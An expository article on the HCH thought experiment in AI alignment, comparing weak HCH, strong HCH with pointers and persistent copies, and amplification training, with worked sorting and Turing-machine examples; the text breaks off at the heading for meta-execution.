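# Weak HCH, strong HCH and meta-execution: three definitions and which one to measure a system against

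## What HCH is and why it has more than one version

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, and each copy can call on the same kind of help. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, introduced the name in January 2016 and credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of using a recursive acronym, an abbreviation that contains itself. Nobody can carry out the process, but it serves as an ideal that several proposals for training AI systems try to approximate.

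*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, a repost of the 2016 text) describes an imaginary man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine replies exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The definition is recursive, because the machine imitates someone who can question an imitation of himself, which can do the same in turn, with no fixed end. Later writers usually call the person H, and H can also be a model that stands in for a person.

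### The tree

HCH is usually pictured as a tree. Each node is one copy of H handling one question. A subtree is a node together with all the nodes it consults, directly or indirectly, and a message is anything passed between two nodes. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes an infinite tree of humans in boxes who split up questions, hand the parts to humans in other boxes and get the answers back immediately.

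A small tree is easy to draw. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by an organisation that ran experiments on splitting hard tasks among many people, takes the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as its example. Suppose H cannot do the sum in one go, and so asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019:

```
What is 351 × 5019?
├── What is 300 × 5019?   →  1,505,700
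└── What is 51 × 5019?    →    255,969
```

H at the top node adds the two replies and answers 1,761,669. Neither lower copy consults anyone, so the tree has only three nodes. If the copy with 51 × 5019 had found it too hard, it could have asked other copies for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and H at the top would not have noticed the difference.

Harder questions need deeper trees. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver describes H facing a mathematical conjecture. H cannot prove it but sees that three lemmas would be enough, so H asks a copy to prove each one. The copy given the first lemma is also stuck and asks for three smaller ones, and so on until a copy gets a lemma it can prove directly. The copies then pass the proofs back up the tree. Vaniver also points out that this is wasteful, because copies in one branch cannot see the work done in others, so different branches may prove the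 same lemma thousands of times.

In the ideal version of HCH, answers also arrive instantly. If consulting a copy took real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the working time of the top node, which, as Ought observes, would defeat the purpose of asking for help. Rafael Harth, another commenter on the 2018 post, describes this as freezing each human's clock until the subtree has finished. He treats HCH as a family of schemes that vary in who the human is and how long each copy may think. He writes that it is unclear whether any human exists for whom an hour per copy would add up to superintelligent answers, and that this depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the conjecture that people can break hard thinking into small, separate pieces.

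### What the ideal is for

Christiano wanted a precise substitute for the vague idea of what a person would conclude after thinking a matter through properly. In 2016 he offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but warned that it had plenty of problems. His related post *Implementing our considered judgment* explains the motive more clearly. If someone had a function J that returned the right answer to any question, they could build a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and does it.

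To define "right", Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question Q with all the ordinary tools (reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle J that he can ask any other question. His final answer is R(Q, J). If J(Q) and R(Q, J) agree for every Q, further reflection does not change his views, and J reflects his considered judgement. For example, to find out whether White wins from some chess position, he asks J about the position after each possible move, or answers directly if the board already shows checkmate. If he handles drawn games properly, his considered judgement about chess is perfect, although his own play is not.

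Christiano concedes in the same post that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He is optimistic about adults because he guesses that they have passed a threshold the child has not. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and, given a few days, has time to use the answer. Christiano does not try to prove this guess, and much of the later argument over HCH is about whether it is right.

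HCH is also used as a target. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on different ways of looking at the idea, compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what someone would want if they knew all the facts, had time to weigh every option and could catch their own biases. Coherent extrapolated volition is a goal without a method for building it, whereas HCH has a structure that a builder can try to approximate. The essay names two schemes that do this: iterated amplification, which trains a model on the answers of an overseer who has the model's help, and debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge.

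### Versions that someone could build

The full process needs an unlimited supply of identical people, so Christiano defined three variants that do not. HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P to forecast the answer a person would give if they could ask HCHᴾ questions. Max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns by trying to raise a score) to look for the output that a human judge will rate highest, where the judge can consult max-HCHᴬ for help with the rating. HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a market instead of a prediction algorithm to forecast the answer of a person who can consult HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

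HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. In HCHᴾ the human relies on P's own imperfect predictions at every level, and Christiano expects worse predictions from it, though it is easier to implement. *Humans consulting HCH*, which words the definition differently, makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning. A learner that maximised a score given by HCH itself would be much more likely to act well, but conventional training can't produce one because nobody can supply that score. None of the three versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed in 2016 that max-HCHᴬ probably matches its learner and that the other two probably fall short. He also thought that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

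Imitative amplification is the training scheme that follows the definition most directly. Someone draws a question q. H answers it, and may put further questions to a model M while doing so. The trainer then adjusts M so that its own answer to q comes closer to the one H gave. As M improves, H with M's help improves as well, so the target keeps moving ahead of the model. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, works out where this process ends if training is perfect:

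M(q) = H(q, M)

The left side is the answer M gives to q alone, and the right side is the answer H gives to q when H can consult M. If the two sides agree for every q, M does what Hugh's machine does. Each reply H gets from M is then also what H would have said with M's help, so expanding the equation repeatedly produces the tree. The model need not contain this tree. Zhu, who warns that people often misunderstand this, explains that the trained agent can reach its answers by any kind of computation, and that the nearest thing to HCH appears only during the amplification step, when many copies of the agent divide up a task.

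The words "for every q" matter in practice. Hubinger assumes that training questions come from a distribution that covers all possible questions. Christiano's earlier *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a problem with taking this literally. If the training questions are random strings, 99.999% of them are garbage, and a predictor could be wrong about every meaningful question with little effect on its overall accuracy. Christiano proposed training the predictor on questions like those that come up in use, by having it also predict which questions people will ask it.

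### When the recursion has no floor

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine, then the perfectly imitated Hugh passes it on too, and so does the next one. Vaniver agreed that this strategy builds an infinite tower in which no one does any work. H can avoid this by answering any question within reach and breaking harder ones into smaller questions. H can also send down the chain of questions so far, so that a copy lower in the tree can notice a loop, such as A depending on B, B on C, and C on A.

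If H always hands q to M unchanged, then H(q, M) is M(q), and the condition M(q) = H(q, M) becomes M(q) = M(q), which every possible answer satisfies. A less artificial case, which Christiano mentions in his post on considered judgement, is a chess game that returns to an earlier position. Suppose H judges position 1 by asking about position 2, and judges position 2 by asking about position 1. "White wins" for both is consistent, and so is "Black wins" for both, though the right answer is a draw.

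Under the HCH post, the commenter cousin_it suggested that one consistent solution might be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes any human who reads it into returning the same text. Another might be an HCH that is irrationally convinced of something, such as the existence of God, with the excuse that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it asked whether a system that only approximates HCH would reach the right solution. Christiano agreed that if the queries are not well-founded, H does not determine a single HCH, and there is a whole class of solutions. Queries are well-founded when every chain of questions ends, after finitely many steps, at a copy of H who asks nothing further. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method finding the good one by itself.

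Christiano had described a form of the problem in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where the bad answer is a virus V that leads him to answer V to any question. He limits each question and answer to a file of at most one gigabyte. Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees at least one J, a possibly randomised way of answering questions, that agrees with the answers he would give with access to J. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one. Christiano thought a pure virus unlikely, partly because he can answer some questions directly and would probably not answer those with V. He was more worried about brute-force searches and circular questions, where strange answers with surprising effects become more plausible. If close scrutiny at every step could not catch such answers, he would fall back on well-founded questions.

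One way to guarantee that the recursion is well-founded is to give it a budget. In Ought's scheme, a global limit n caps the total number of calls to H, and each copy of H assigns part of its remaining budget to each question it sends out. When n is finite, no chain of questions can run forever, so H's behaviour determines the answer. HCH is the limiting case in which n is unbounded.

Kennaway objected even to a recursion that ends. He argued that if Hugh only asks about smaller questions, the result is at best the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. This concedes a lot, because a tree can hold far more hours of thought than a lifetime, so it could contain answers that would take Hugh ten thousand years to reach alone. Zhu describes the aim in these terms, as what H would think about a topic after an arbitrarily long time.

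### What the definition leaves open

Christiano's original text specifies only that Hugh's machine takes a question and gives an answer. It leaves open what a message may contain and what happens to a copy after it replies. A message might be only plain text, or it might include a pointer, a short name for some message or node that H can follow or pass on without reading what it names. After replying, the copy might vanish, or H might be able to ask it a follow-up question, which it would understand in light of the first.

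Both gaps matter. Ought gives each H fifteen minutes and considers the task of sorting a list with a million elements. If messages hold only plain text, the list is too long to give to the first H, but a pointer to it fits on one line. Hubinger notes that his training equation also leaves the format of M's output open, and that the choice of format separates weak HCH from strong HCH.

The three versions fill the gaps in the definition of HCH differently. In weak HCH, a node sends a text question to a fresh copy and receives a text answer. Strong HCH lets a node return to a copy it has already consulted and put pointers in its messages, including pointers to other copies. In meta-execution, a scheme Christiano proposed, copies of an agent also use pointers to work out what the whole agent should do next.

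Another exchange under the 2018 post shows how much the choice of definition can matter. cousin_it asked what the hardest problem would be for a limited tree in which each human thinks for one day and sends ten queries, with ten levels in all. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, or some three million years of thought. Christiano estimated "in the ballpark of 'go from no calculus to general relativity'", at least with pointers allowed, and added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. Christiano did not reply in the thread, so his estimate remains an intuition, and it applies to a stronger model than the one the post defines.

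The meaning of "HCH" has changed. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, in 2016 it meant the process with Hugh and his machine, which people now call weak HCH. The change followed a later post by Christiano, "Strong HCH", that extended the definition. By 2018, according to Zhu, most people still took "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano meant the strong one. He was not fully consistent, since in the exchange about general relativity he treated pointers as something to add to the model. *Epistemology of HCH* uses "HCH" for both versions, on the grounds that the questions worth asking are the same even where the answers differ. Those differences matter for claims about what HCH can do or how it might fail, so readers of the older posts have to check which process the writer meant.

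## Weak HCH: questions and answers only

In weak HCH, a node can interact with another copy of H only by sending it a question in plain text and reading its text reply.

A call begins when a question reaches a fresh copy of H. The copy knows what H knew at the start, plus the text of the question. It does not know who asked, how deep in the tree it sits or what other nodes are doing, unless the question includes that information. It has a fixed amount of time to work, and whenever it wants help it can send a question to another fresh copy. Its clock stops until the answer arrives. Ought pictures the copy in a small workspace, with the question at the top, the sub-questions asked so far and their answers below, and a place for the reply. The copy ceases to exist when it sends its reply, and anything it worked out but did not write down is lost.

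The copy keeps its own memory during the call, so it can choose its third question based on the first two answers. This is hard to reproduce in experiments with real people, because if the organisers stop the clock while a person waits for an answer, that person gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock after each sub-question and give the workspace to a new worker, who has only the written notes to work from.

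### What the rules forbid

A node can't ask the same copy a second question. If a copy replies that a tower is "324 tall", the node can't ask it whether that means metres or feet. It has to ask a new copy, which knows nothing about the first one's measurements and has to find the height again. A copy that doesn't understand its question can't check with the sender either. Vaniver, commenting under Christiano's post, suggests that such a copy could reply that it doesn't know how to make progress. The sender can then reword the question and ask another copy.

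A node also can't refer to another copy's work. If it writes "Use the list the other copy made," the copy that gets the question has no way to reach that list, so the node has to paste the list into the question.

Christiano's definition doesn't limit the length of messages, but H has limited time, so a message too long to read in that time is useless. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger allows questions and answers to be any finite strings of ordinary language and assumes that H works in polynomial time. This means H's working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which also limits how much text H can read or write.

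### Long work in short messages

A job that needs more time than one node has can still get done if each copy writes down its progress for the next. H works on a problem, puts the problem and the notes into a new question, and asks a fresh copy to carry on. Ought calls the general technique iteration and writes it like this for three calls:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Here x is the problem, the number is how many calls remain, and the last item is the previous partial answer. The innermost call runs first, with no previous partial answer. Its partial answer goes to the next call, whose partial answer goes to the last call.

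Zhu's argument in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* also relies on copies passing on partial progress. If they can, weak HCH can emulate one person thinking for a very long time. It can then emulate a team of such people, and then a team of teams. A corporation is roughly teams of teams of people doing mental work, so Zhu concludes that weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy as large as that of the United States.

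The argument depends mostly on the first step. The notes have to record what matters about the work so far, and the next copy has to read them with enough time left to add something. Notes can easily do this for a chess position, but they may not for a half-formed feel for an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and Zhu gives no estimate of how much would be lost. The later steps have the same difficulty, because the members of an emulated team can only talk through text. To continue a meeting, a node might send a copy the transcript and ask what the engineer says next. Once the transcript is too long to read, someone has to summarise it.

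Hubinger's paper gives an example in which no information is lost between copies of H. H has to run a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, by fixed rules. The question contains the machine's current state and everything on the tape. H carries out one step, writes the new state and tape into a question, and sends it to a fresh copy, which does the same. The copy that sees the machine stop replies "accept" or "reject", and every copy above it passes that answer up unchanged. No copy needs to understand the computation, but the whole tape must fit in one question.

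### Chains and trees

In both weak and strong HCH, a copy can consult several others, but examples like this may lead some readers to think that only strong HCH branches. In a forum thread comparing recursive approaches to alignment, one contributor said that weak HCH uses linear recursion, in which each copy consults just one other. The person who had started the thread could see how a chain would compute a factorial, since 5! needs only 4!, which needs only 3!. But they asked how a chain could deal with "Should I get laser eye surgery?", which naturally splits into several questions, and pointed out that Zhu describes weak HCH as a tree. The contributor reread the definitions and corrected the answer.

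The 2016 definition of HCH describes a tree, since it sets no limit on how many questions Hugh may ask. It is easy to misread as a chain because it has Hugh consulting a copy of Hugh, who consults a copy of Hugh, and so on. The tree is a chain only when every node asks a single question. In Zhu's example of splitting up mathematical work, the tree branches immediately, as H thinks of several angles of attack and each becomes a new problem for a different copy.

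### Putting 1,024 events in order

The drawbacks of the rules are easier to see in a task with exact numbers. In this example, a file has 1,024 pages in no particular order, and each page records one event and its date. Any node can look up a page by its number, but no node can write in the file. If nodes could write there, they could leave notes for one another, and the process would no longer be weak HCH. The task is to put the events in date order, with events on the same day in page order. The message cap leaves a node room to read its question and two answers, each naming one event.

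No answer can hold the finished list, so nobody can simply ask for it. Someone who wants it has to ask for one place at a time, "Which event is k-th?", for every k from 1 to 1,024. Each question goes to a new top node, and the person asking can include the previous answer in it:

```
Event 417 is on page 88, dated 3 March 1871. Which is event 418?
├── First event after (page 88, 3 March 1871) on pages 1–512?
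│       →  page 301, 9 April 1871
└── First event after (page 88, 3 March 1871) on pages 513–1,024?
        →  page 740, 20 March 1871
```

H at the top compares the two replies and answers with page 740. The copies below it keep splitting their ranges in half, and after ten halvings there are 1,024 copies at the bottom with one page each. A bottom copy replies with the event on its page if that event comes after the one on page 88, and otherwise replies "none". Each node above the bottom level passes up the earlier of its two answers. Answering the question takes 2,047 nodes and 1,024 look-ups.

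The nodes can't safely skip any page, since an unread page could hold event 418. They could skip the 417 pages already placed only if the question listed them, but that list would be far over the message cap. So answering each of the 1,024 questions requires looking at essentially every page, and finding the full order takes about 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 look-ups and about two million nodes.

Almost all of this is repetition. A person with a desk would sort the pages once and read down the pile. In weak HCH, even if a copy managed to put pages 1 to 512 in order, it could not save the result, because the list is too long for its reply and the copy disappears once it has replied. Raising the message cap reduces the number of look-ups in proportion. If an answer has room for 32 events, each question can ask for the next 32, and the job takes 32 passes through the file, or 32,768 look-ups.

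### What a number can name

H can also answer "Which event is 418th?" without being told the 417th. A node can ask how many events happened before some date, then try an earlier or later date depending on the count, until it finds the right day. If the events span a century, this takes at most sixteen counts of 1,024 look-ups each, and a little more work finds the page. "Event 418" therefore works as a name even though no list of the events exists, because any copy that receives it can repeat the search to find the event.

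Hubinger's follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, uses the same idea to run a Turing machine whose tape is too long to fit in any message. A node asks what state the machine is in after step 900, or which symbol is one cell to the left of its head (the part that reads and writes) at that point. The copy that gets the question answers it by asking about step 899, and so on back to the starting state. Each question contains only the original problem and one or two numbers, which stay short even when the machine runs for trillions of steps. With this method, Hubinger proves that weak HCH can solve any problem that a machine can solve in exponential time.

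Numbering works here because the question and the file allow only one right answer, so two copies that recompute it separately will agree. This is why the event file needs its rule about same-day events. Without it, one copy might put the event on page 12 before the one on page 90 and another the reverse, and the final list could contain one event twice and miss the other.

Work that depends on judgement is harder to number. If one copy has to write paragraph 12 of the best possible report on a subject and another has to write paragraph 13, they will probably have different reports in mind. The second copy could first ask for paragraph 12, but it would get the same paragraph the reader got only if H always answers the same question in the same way. If a draft or proof exists only because a particular node happened to produce it, other nodes can't retrieve it by number and can use it only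 if someone sends them the text.

### Doing the same work many times

The tree grows quickly when every answer is recomputed. In the scheme from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a node that needs the machine's state after some step asks three questions about the step before: one for the state and the symbol under the head, and one for the symbol on each side. Each of those leads to further questions about the step before that. The number of nodes more than doubles with every step, so following the machine for twenty steps takes tens of millions of nodes, even though the tree contains at most 441 different questions.

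Ordinary research would have the same trouble. Vaniver complains that separate branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times. Suppose that proving a lemma takes a four-level subtree, with ten questions per node and one day of work at each node. That is 1,111 days of work, or about three years. If a thousand branches need the lemma and each proves it separately, the total is about three thousand years. A node near the top could avoid this by getting the lemma proved once and copying it into every question below. But it would have to guess in advance that the lemma will be useful, and the statement would have to be short enough to send.

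Ought describes a remedy called caching, which saves each of H's responses and reuses it when the same input recurs. If H always responds to the same input in the same way, caching reduces computation without changing the answer, so Ought treats it as a matter for practical systems and sets it aside when asking what amplification could achieve in theory. Caching would cut the tens of millions of nodes in the Turing machine example to a few hundred. It would help less with the lemma, because two branches are unlikely to word it identically. Ought suggests that a system could learn to recognise when two differently worded questions probably mean the same thing.

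### Three million years, one day at a time

Waste does not matter in the ideal tree, which has no budget, but it does in cousin_it's limited tree. That tree has ten levels and ten questions per node, and its three million years of thought are split into separate days. Nine-tenths of that time is spent at the bottom level, where a billion copies each work for a day on one question and cannot ask for help.

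In principle, these days can still add up to one long train of thought. A node can ask its first copy to continue some notes, give the result to its second copy, and so on through all ten, while each of those copies does the same with the copies below it. The notes would then pass through every node in the tree, one after another. Each copy would have to read and improve them within its day.

Christiano assumed pointers when he guessed that such a tree could get as far as general relativity, so his guess doesn't apply to weak HCH. He also said that whether the tree could get that far depends on the human.

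cousin_it's doubt, that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus, applies with most force to the weak version. Suppose that a copy halfway down the tree needs calculus to answer its question. Whatever it learns has to come from texts that it can read in a day, and its understanding vanishes with its reply. The next copy that needs calculus starts from the beginning.

Weak HCH could plausibly check a theory that someone has already written down, even if no copy is fluent. Each copy might check a single line of a derivation, much as each copy in Hubinger's proof carries out a single step of the machine. Finding a theory seems harder to divide into day-sized pieces, because the person choosing what to try next needs some grasp of the whole.

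Extra time alone would not settle this. To make it plausible that long reflection can achieve surprising things, Zhu argues that someone with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years, given several assumptions about how much longer less able people need to make the same progress. cousin_it's tree provides less than one six-hundredth of that time. Three more levels would be enough to exceed it, but each copy would still have only one day to read its notes.

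Zhu considers almost the same case as cousin_it, asking how the HCH of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where the copies could build up knowledge in a shared memory, though he says he is still somewhat confused about the details.

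## Strong HCH: subtrees that can be remembered and passed on

Strong HCH lifts two of the restrictions on weak HCH. A node can return to a copy it has already consulted, and that copy remembers the earlier exchange (persistence). Messages can contain pointers as well as plain text. Either change can exist without the other, and they help with different things, though people usually treat them together.

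The two kinds of pointer also have different origins. Ought says that pointers to texts and other data come from annotated functional programming, a separate idea, while follow-up messages and pointers to copies come from "Strong HCH". Christiano also separates the two, describing meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a further step. By that account, strong HCH adds only pointers to copies. But Hubinger uses the name for a version whose pointers lead to text, so in practice it now covers both kinds.

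### Going back to the same copy

In weak HCH, a node that gets the reply "324 tall" must have the tower measured again to learn the unit. If the subtree persists, the node can ask the copy that gave the reply.

Ought shows how this works with questions about sports fields. A node creates a copy that has received no messages and gets a pointer to it, @1. It asks @1 for the size of a football field and receives an answer and a second pointer, @2, to the copy as it is after that exchange. The node can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?", which would make no sense to a fresh copy. @1 still points to the copy as it was before the football question, and the node can return to either version as often as it likes.

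A copy that is consulted again remembers more than the text of its reply. It may recall an approach it nearly tried or a doubt it left out, and it still has pointers to the copies it consulted. Returning to one copy therefore makes the whole subtree beneath it available again.

Ought points out that nobody can save a real person's state of mind and resume from it several times. In an experiment, a different worker would have to answer the follow-up question from the first worker's notes.

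Persistence alone, with messages still limited to plain text, speeds up the earlier sorting task, in which 1,024 pages each record one event and its date. The tree splits the pages in half ten times, as before, but now the copies remain available. A copy at the bottom reads its one page and remembers it. A copy higher up remembers, for each of its two halves, the earliest event it has not yet passed on. When someone asks it for the next event, it replies with the earlier of the two and gets a replacement from the half that supplied it. The person at the top asks for the next event 1,024 times, and the events come out in date order.

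Each page needs only one look-up, so the job takes 1,024 look-ups, compared with 1,048,576 in weak HCH. Copies make comparisons at ten levels, with at most one comparison per event at each level, so the job takes fewer than 10,240 comparisons.

But the finished order is spread across the memories of 2,047 copies and never exists as a list. Only the person who asked for it can reach the copy at the top. If someone in another branch needs to know which event came 418th, the person who asked for the order has to look it up and send the answer as text. Without pointers, a node that returns to a subtree can share only what it can write out.

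### Pointers in messages

Pointers let a node pass on something too large for it to write out. In Ought's notation, a node puts square brackets around part of its question, as in "What is [300] * [5019]?" The copy that receives this sees "What is #1 * #2?" It can open #2 and read the number, or send another copy the question "Is #1 equal to 1?" without opening #1. A node can pass on a whole novel the same way, using a pointer that opens to a sentence or so and another pointer, which opens to the next sentence, and so on to the end.

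With pointers, H can sort the events the way a textbook would:

```
Put the events on [pages 1–1,024] in date order.
├── Put the events on [pages 1–512] in date order.      →  [list A]
├── Put the events on [pages 513–1,024] in date order.  →  [list B]
└── Merge [list A] and [list B].                        →  [list C]
```

Each half goes to its own subtree, which splits it again until a copy has a single page. A list is one event and a pointer to the rest. To merge two lists, a copy opens both, compares the two events it sees and picks the earlier one. It then asks a fresh copy to merge what is left, and replies with the event it picked and a pointer to that copy's result. If one of the lists is empty, the copy replies with the pointer to the other without reading it. No copy sees more than two events, so the merge stays within the message cap.

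Merging two lists with n events between them takes at most n − 1 comparisons, because the last event has nothing left to beat. The final merge takes at most 1,023. The two merges before it take at most 511 each, and the tally continues down to the 512 merges of single events at the bottom, which take one comparison each:

1,023 + 2 × 511 + 4 × 255 + … + 512 × 1 = 9,217

The number of nodes falls from about two million in weak HCH to at most 12,287. Of these, 2,047 divide up the pages or read them, at most 9,217 make a comparison, and 1,023 find that one of their lists has run out.

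Haridi, Wu and colleagues note in their work on how people sort that any exact method based on comparing pairs needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 1,024 events, the worst case requires about 8,770 comparisons, because there are 1,024! possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number remaining. H comes within about five per cent of that limit without ever holding more than a tiny part of the list.

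Any later message can also include the finished list, because a pointer to it takes up one line. A node that wants the 418th event could reach it by following 417 links. If it expects to look up many events, it could first ask a subtree to rearrange the list as a tree that splits in half at each step, which puts every event ten steps away.

Pointers also help with work that other nodes cannot recompute, such as a paragraph of a report. A pointer leads to the paragraph a particular node wrote, even if another copy would have written it differently.

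Pointers alone do not let a node question whoever wrote that paragraph. Ought describes a partial substitute, a command called "reflect" that gives a node a pointer to a record of the computation so far. If the record includes the nodes above it, a node that is unsure which unit to reply in can ask a fresh copy to read the record and work out which is most useful. Ought says this can replace direct questions to some extent, as long as the nodes' unwritten thoughts matter little compared with what they wrote. Pointers to full records can therefore provide much of what persistence does, whereas persistence without pointers has no comparable way to pass on a long list. Pointers alone are also enough for the gain in formal power, since Hubinger's proof about strong HCH uses only pointers to text.

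### An expert that many nodes can consult

When a version has both features, a node can introduce copies to one another. In Ought's example, a node asks one copy to let two others debate a question and to return a list of their arguments. The message is one short sentence containing three pointers.

This combination is relevant to cousin_it's doubt about the limited tree, in which each person thinks for one day and sends ten queries. If the one-day limit applies to each reply rather than to a copy's whole life, a node can spend all ten queries on one copy and have it study calculus for ten days. The node can include a pointer to that student in its answer. The node above passes the pointer to the next copy it consults, which adds ten more days of study. After a hundred nodes have done this, the student has studied for 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and any node that receives the pointer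 can ask a question of someone fluent in calculus.

Christiano guessed that such a tree with pointers could reach general relativity, but he did not specify what the pointers would point to. The guess is easier to believe if they point to long-lived copies of H rather than to text, because an experienced mathematician knows things that do not fit into notes. It still depends on whether H can learn physics alone from textbooks that other copies of H have written.

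### Whether the copies share a memory

Published descriptions of strong HCH differ on how much the copies can share. Ought, Hubinger and Zhu give definitions, as does a commenter on one of Christiano's posts about training by amplification. In the commenter's definition, a human who consults a subtree can remember its ID and consult it again later, and can also send messages that contain pointers to other copies. The table compares these definitions with Christiano's description of meta-execution, which includes strong HCH.

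| Account | Going back to a copy | What a pointer can name | Can nodes overwrite what others read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Yes | Data and copies | No |
| Hubinger | Not mentioned | Text of any size, which can contain more pointers | Not mentioned |
| *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* | Copies communicate directly | Not mentioned | Yes, in a shared external memory |
| Forum commenter | Yes, by the subtree's ID | Other copies | Not mentioned |
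| Christiano, on meta-execution | Yes | Messages and copies | No |

Most gaps in the table are differences of emphasis. Hubinger needs pointers to text for his proof, so he has no reason to mention follow-up questions. The commenter focuses on follow-up questions and treats pointers as an extra. Only Zhu's shared memory, which the copies can "read and write", conflicts directly with another account.

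Christiano's writing does not support a writable memory. In meta-execution, neither messages nor copies can be changed once made. Ought treats the copies in strong HCH the same way, for a reason that applies to any tree of this kind. H's job at each node is to return whatever most helps the node that asked. If H could also alter a text that distant nodes depend on, H would have to consider effects on work that H knows nothing about, and it would be much less clear what counted as good behaviour.

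Christiano's endorsement of Zhu's account settles little about the memory. Zhu wrote that Christiano had asked for serious errors in earlier drafts to be corrected and had no major disagreements with the FAQ, but might have expressed many small points differently. Christiano's own description of how messages behave is better evidence on this detail.

Suppose two branches both hold the pointer @1 to the same copy, and a node in the first branch tells that copy about a useful lemma. The node gets back @2, which points to a version that knows the lemma. The second branch still holds @1, which points to the version that was never told. Branches therefore cannot leave messages for each other in a shared copy, and "direct" communication between them means only that both can consult a copy that neither of them created.

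The nodes can still get most of what Zhu describes by passing the memory along. Each question includes a pointer to a library of results so far. Each reply includes a pointer to an enlarged library, and the asker puts that pointer in its next question. If every node does this and asks its questions one at a time, each node has access to everything earlier nodes found. If a thousand branches need the same lemma, the first proves it and the rest look it up.

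This arrangement depends on the nodes' cooperation, since anyone who forgets to pass on the library loses what others have added. It also fails when a node sends out ten questions at once, because the ten branches start with the same library and their copies don't include one another's additions until the node combines them. In the ideal process, asking one question at a time doesn't slow H down, because H's clock stops during each consultation. In a real system, the time saved by working in parallel may be worth some duplicated proofs.

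Ought discusses ways of allowing things to change, but as separate mechanisms. In one, which it confusingly calls "persistence", a node's workspace stays open after it has replied, and other workers keep improving it. The answer to a question about the number of cars in the United States might start as "I don't know" and get better over time. When an answer changes, the system marks the workspaces that used it as stale, so that someone will revise them. Ought leaves open how to choose which workspace to revise next and how to divide a budget among them. Another mechanism is a pointer that nobody can copy and that works for only one message, with the reply supplying a new one. Ought proposes this for dealing with an outside user, whose state changes during a conversation.

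### When H never has to divide the task

The commenter who described remembered subtrees also raised an objection to them that applies even if messages contain no pointers. It concerns training, where H consults a model M that may already be more capable than H. In the usual set-up, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), H has to pick subquestions for M to answer.

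If M can remember, H can skip the subquestions, give the whole problem to one copy of M, and keep asking that copy to take its answer further. The commenter points out that H's own step is the only place in training where anyone explicitly divides a question. At every lower level, questions are divided only to the extent that M has learned to imitate a process that divides them. So if H stops dividing questions, nothing in the scheme depends on dividing tasks. The scheme becomes a model with plenty of time to think overseeing the training of a successor that gets less. The commenter allows that this might work too, but sees abandoning factored cognition as a loss and asks why the scheme would still need a human.

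In weak HCH, this shortcut doesn't help H, because M returns the answer it would have given anyway. To improve on that answer, H has to split the question up or have fresh copies continue from written notes. With persistence, the same copy can think for longer. The difference is one of degree, since continuing from notes also allows more time on an undivided problem. But notes carry over only what a fresh copy can read and understand in one session, so H has to break the work into stages.

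The objection has less force against the ideal version, where every copy is the same person as H. Questioning one copy indefinitely then amounts to letting one person think for a very long time, which is close to the original aim of HCH. This is a legitimate way to reach a considered judgement, though not obviously a safe one. Christiano says the key challenge of amplification is making sure that a system does not acquire new preferences as it becomes more capable. Someone who thinks about a problem alone for a thousand years might well acquire some, and has more opportunity to do so than a copy that starts fresh each morning.

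The commenter suggests telling H not to do this. M would then learn from an H who follows the rule, which helps, but the rule is hard to word. "Never consult the same copy twice" removes persistence altogether. H could obey "Only ask for something smaller than the question you were given" by asking one copy for the next step a thousand times, and that copy would still do all the work. The commenter also worries that any such restriction turns persistence into a trade of security for capability, when it was supposed to be a plain improvement.

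A cap on the total work of each copy, counted over all its replies, is easier to check than a rule about intentions. Christiano's budget for meta-execution does not impose such a cap. A node transfers part of its own budget with every message that expects a reply, so H can keep adding to the same copy's budget. The total remains limited, but one copy can receive nearly all of it. A lifetime cap would make H consult a new copy once a copy had used up its time. Because old versions of a copy remain available, the cap has to count only the work in each version's own history. Otherwise, a thousand nodes that each asked the same expert one question would use up its cap.

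A strict cap of this kind keeps the gains on work that splits into pieces but loses those that come from long experience. The merge sort with pointers still works, because each copy in it replies only once. The version that relies on persistence alone fails. If copies may reply only 32 times, the top copy has to retire after 32 events, and it can't tell a successor how to reach the subtrees below it. The calculus student example also fails, because it depends on one copy building up three years of experience.

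A time limit also restrains a strong model less than it restrains a person. If M can do in one reply what takes a person a year, a one-day cap won't stop M from finishing a task without dividing it. The trainers would have to tighten the cap as M improved, or instead limit how much of the task each copy may take on, which is harder to measure than hours.

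## Meta-execution: deciding what to do through pointers

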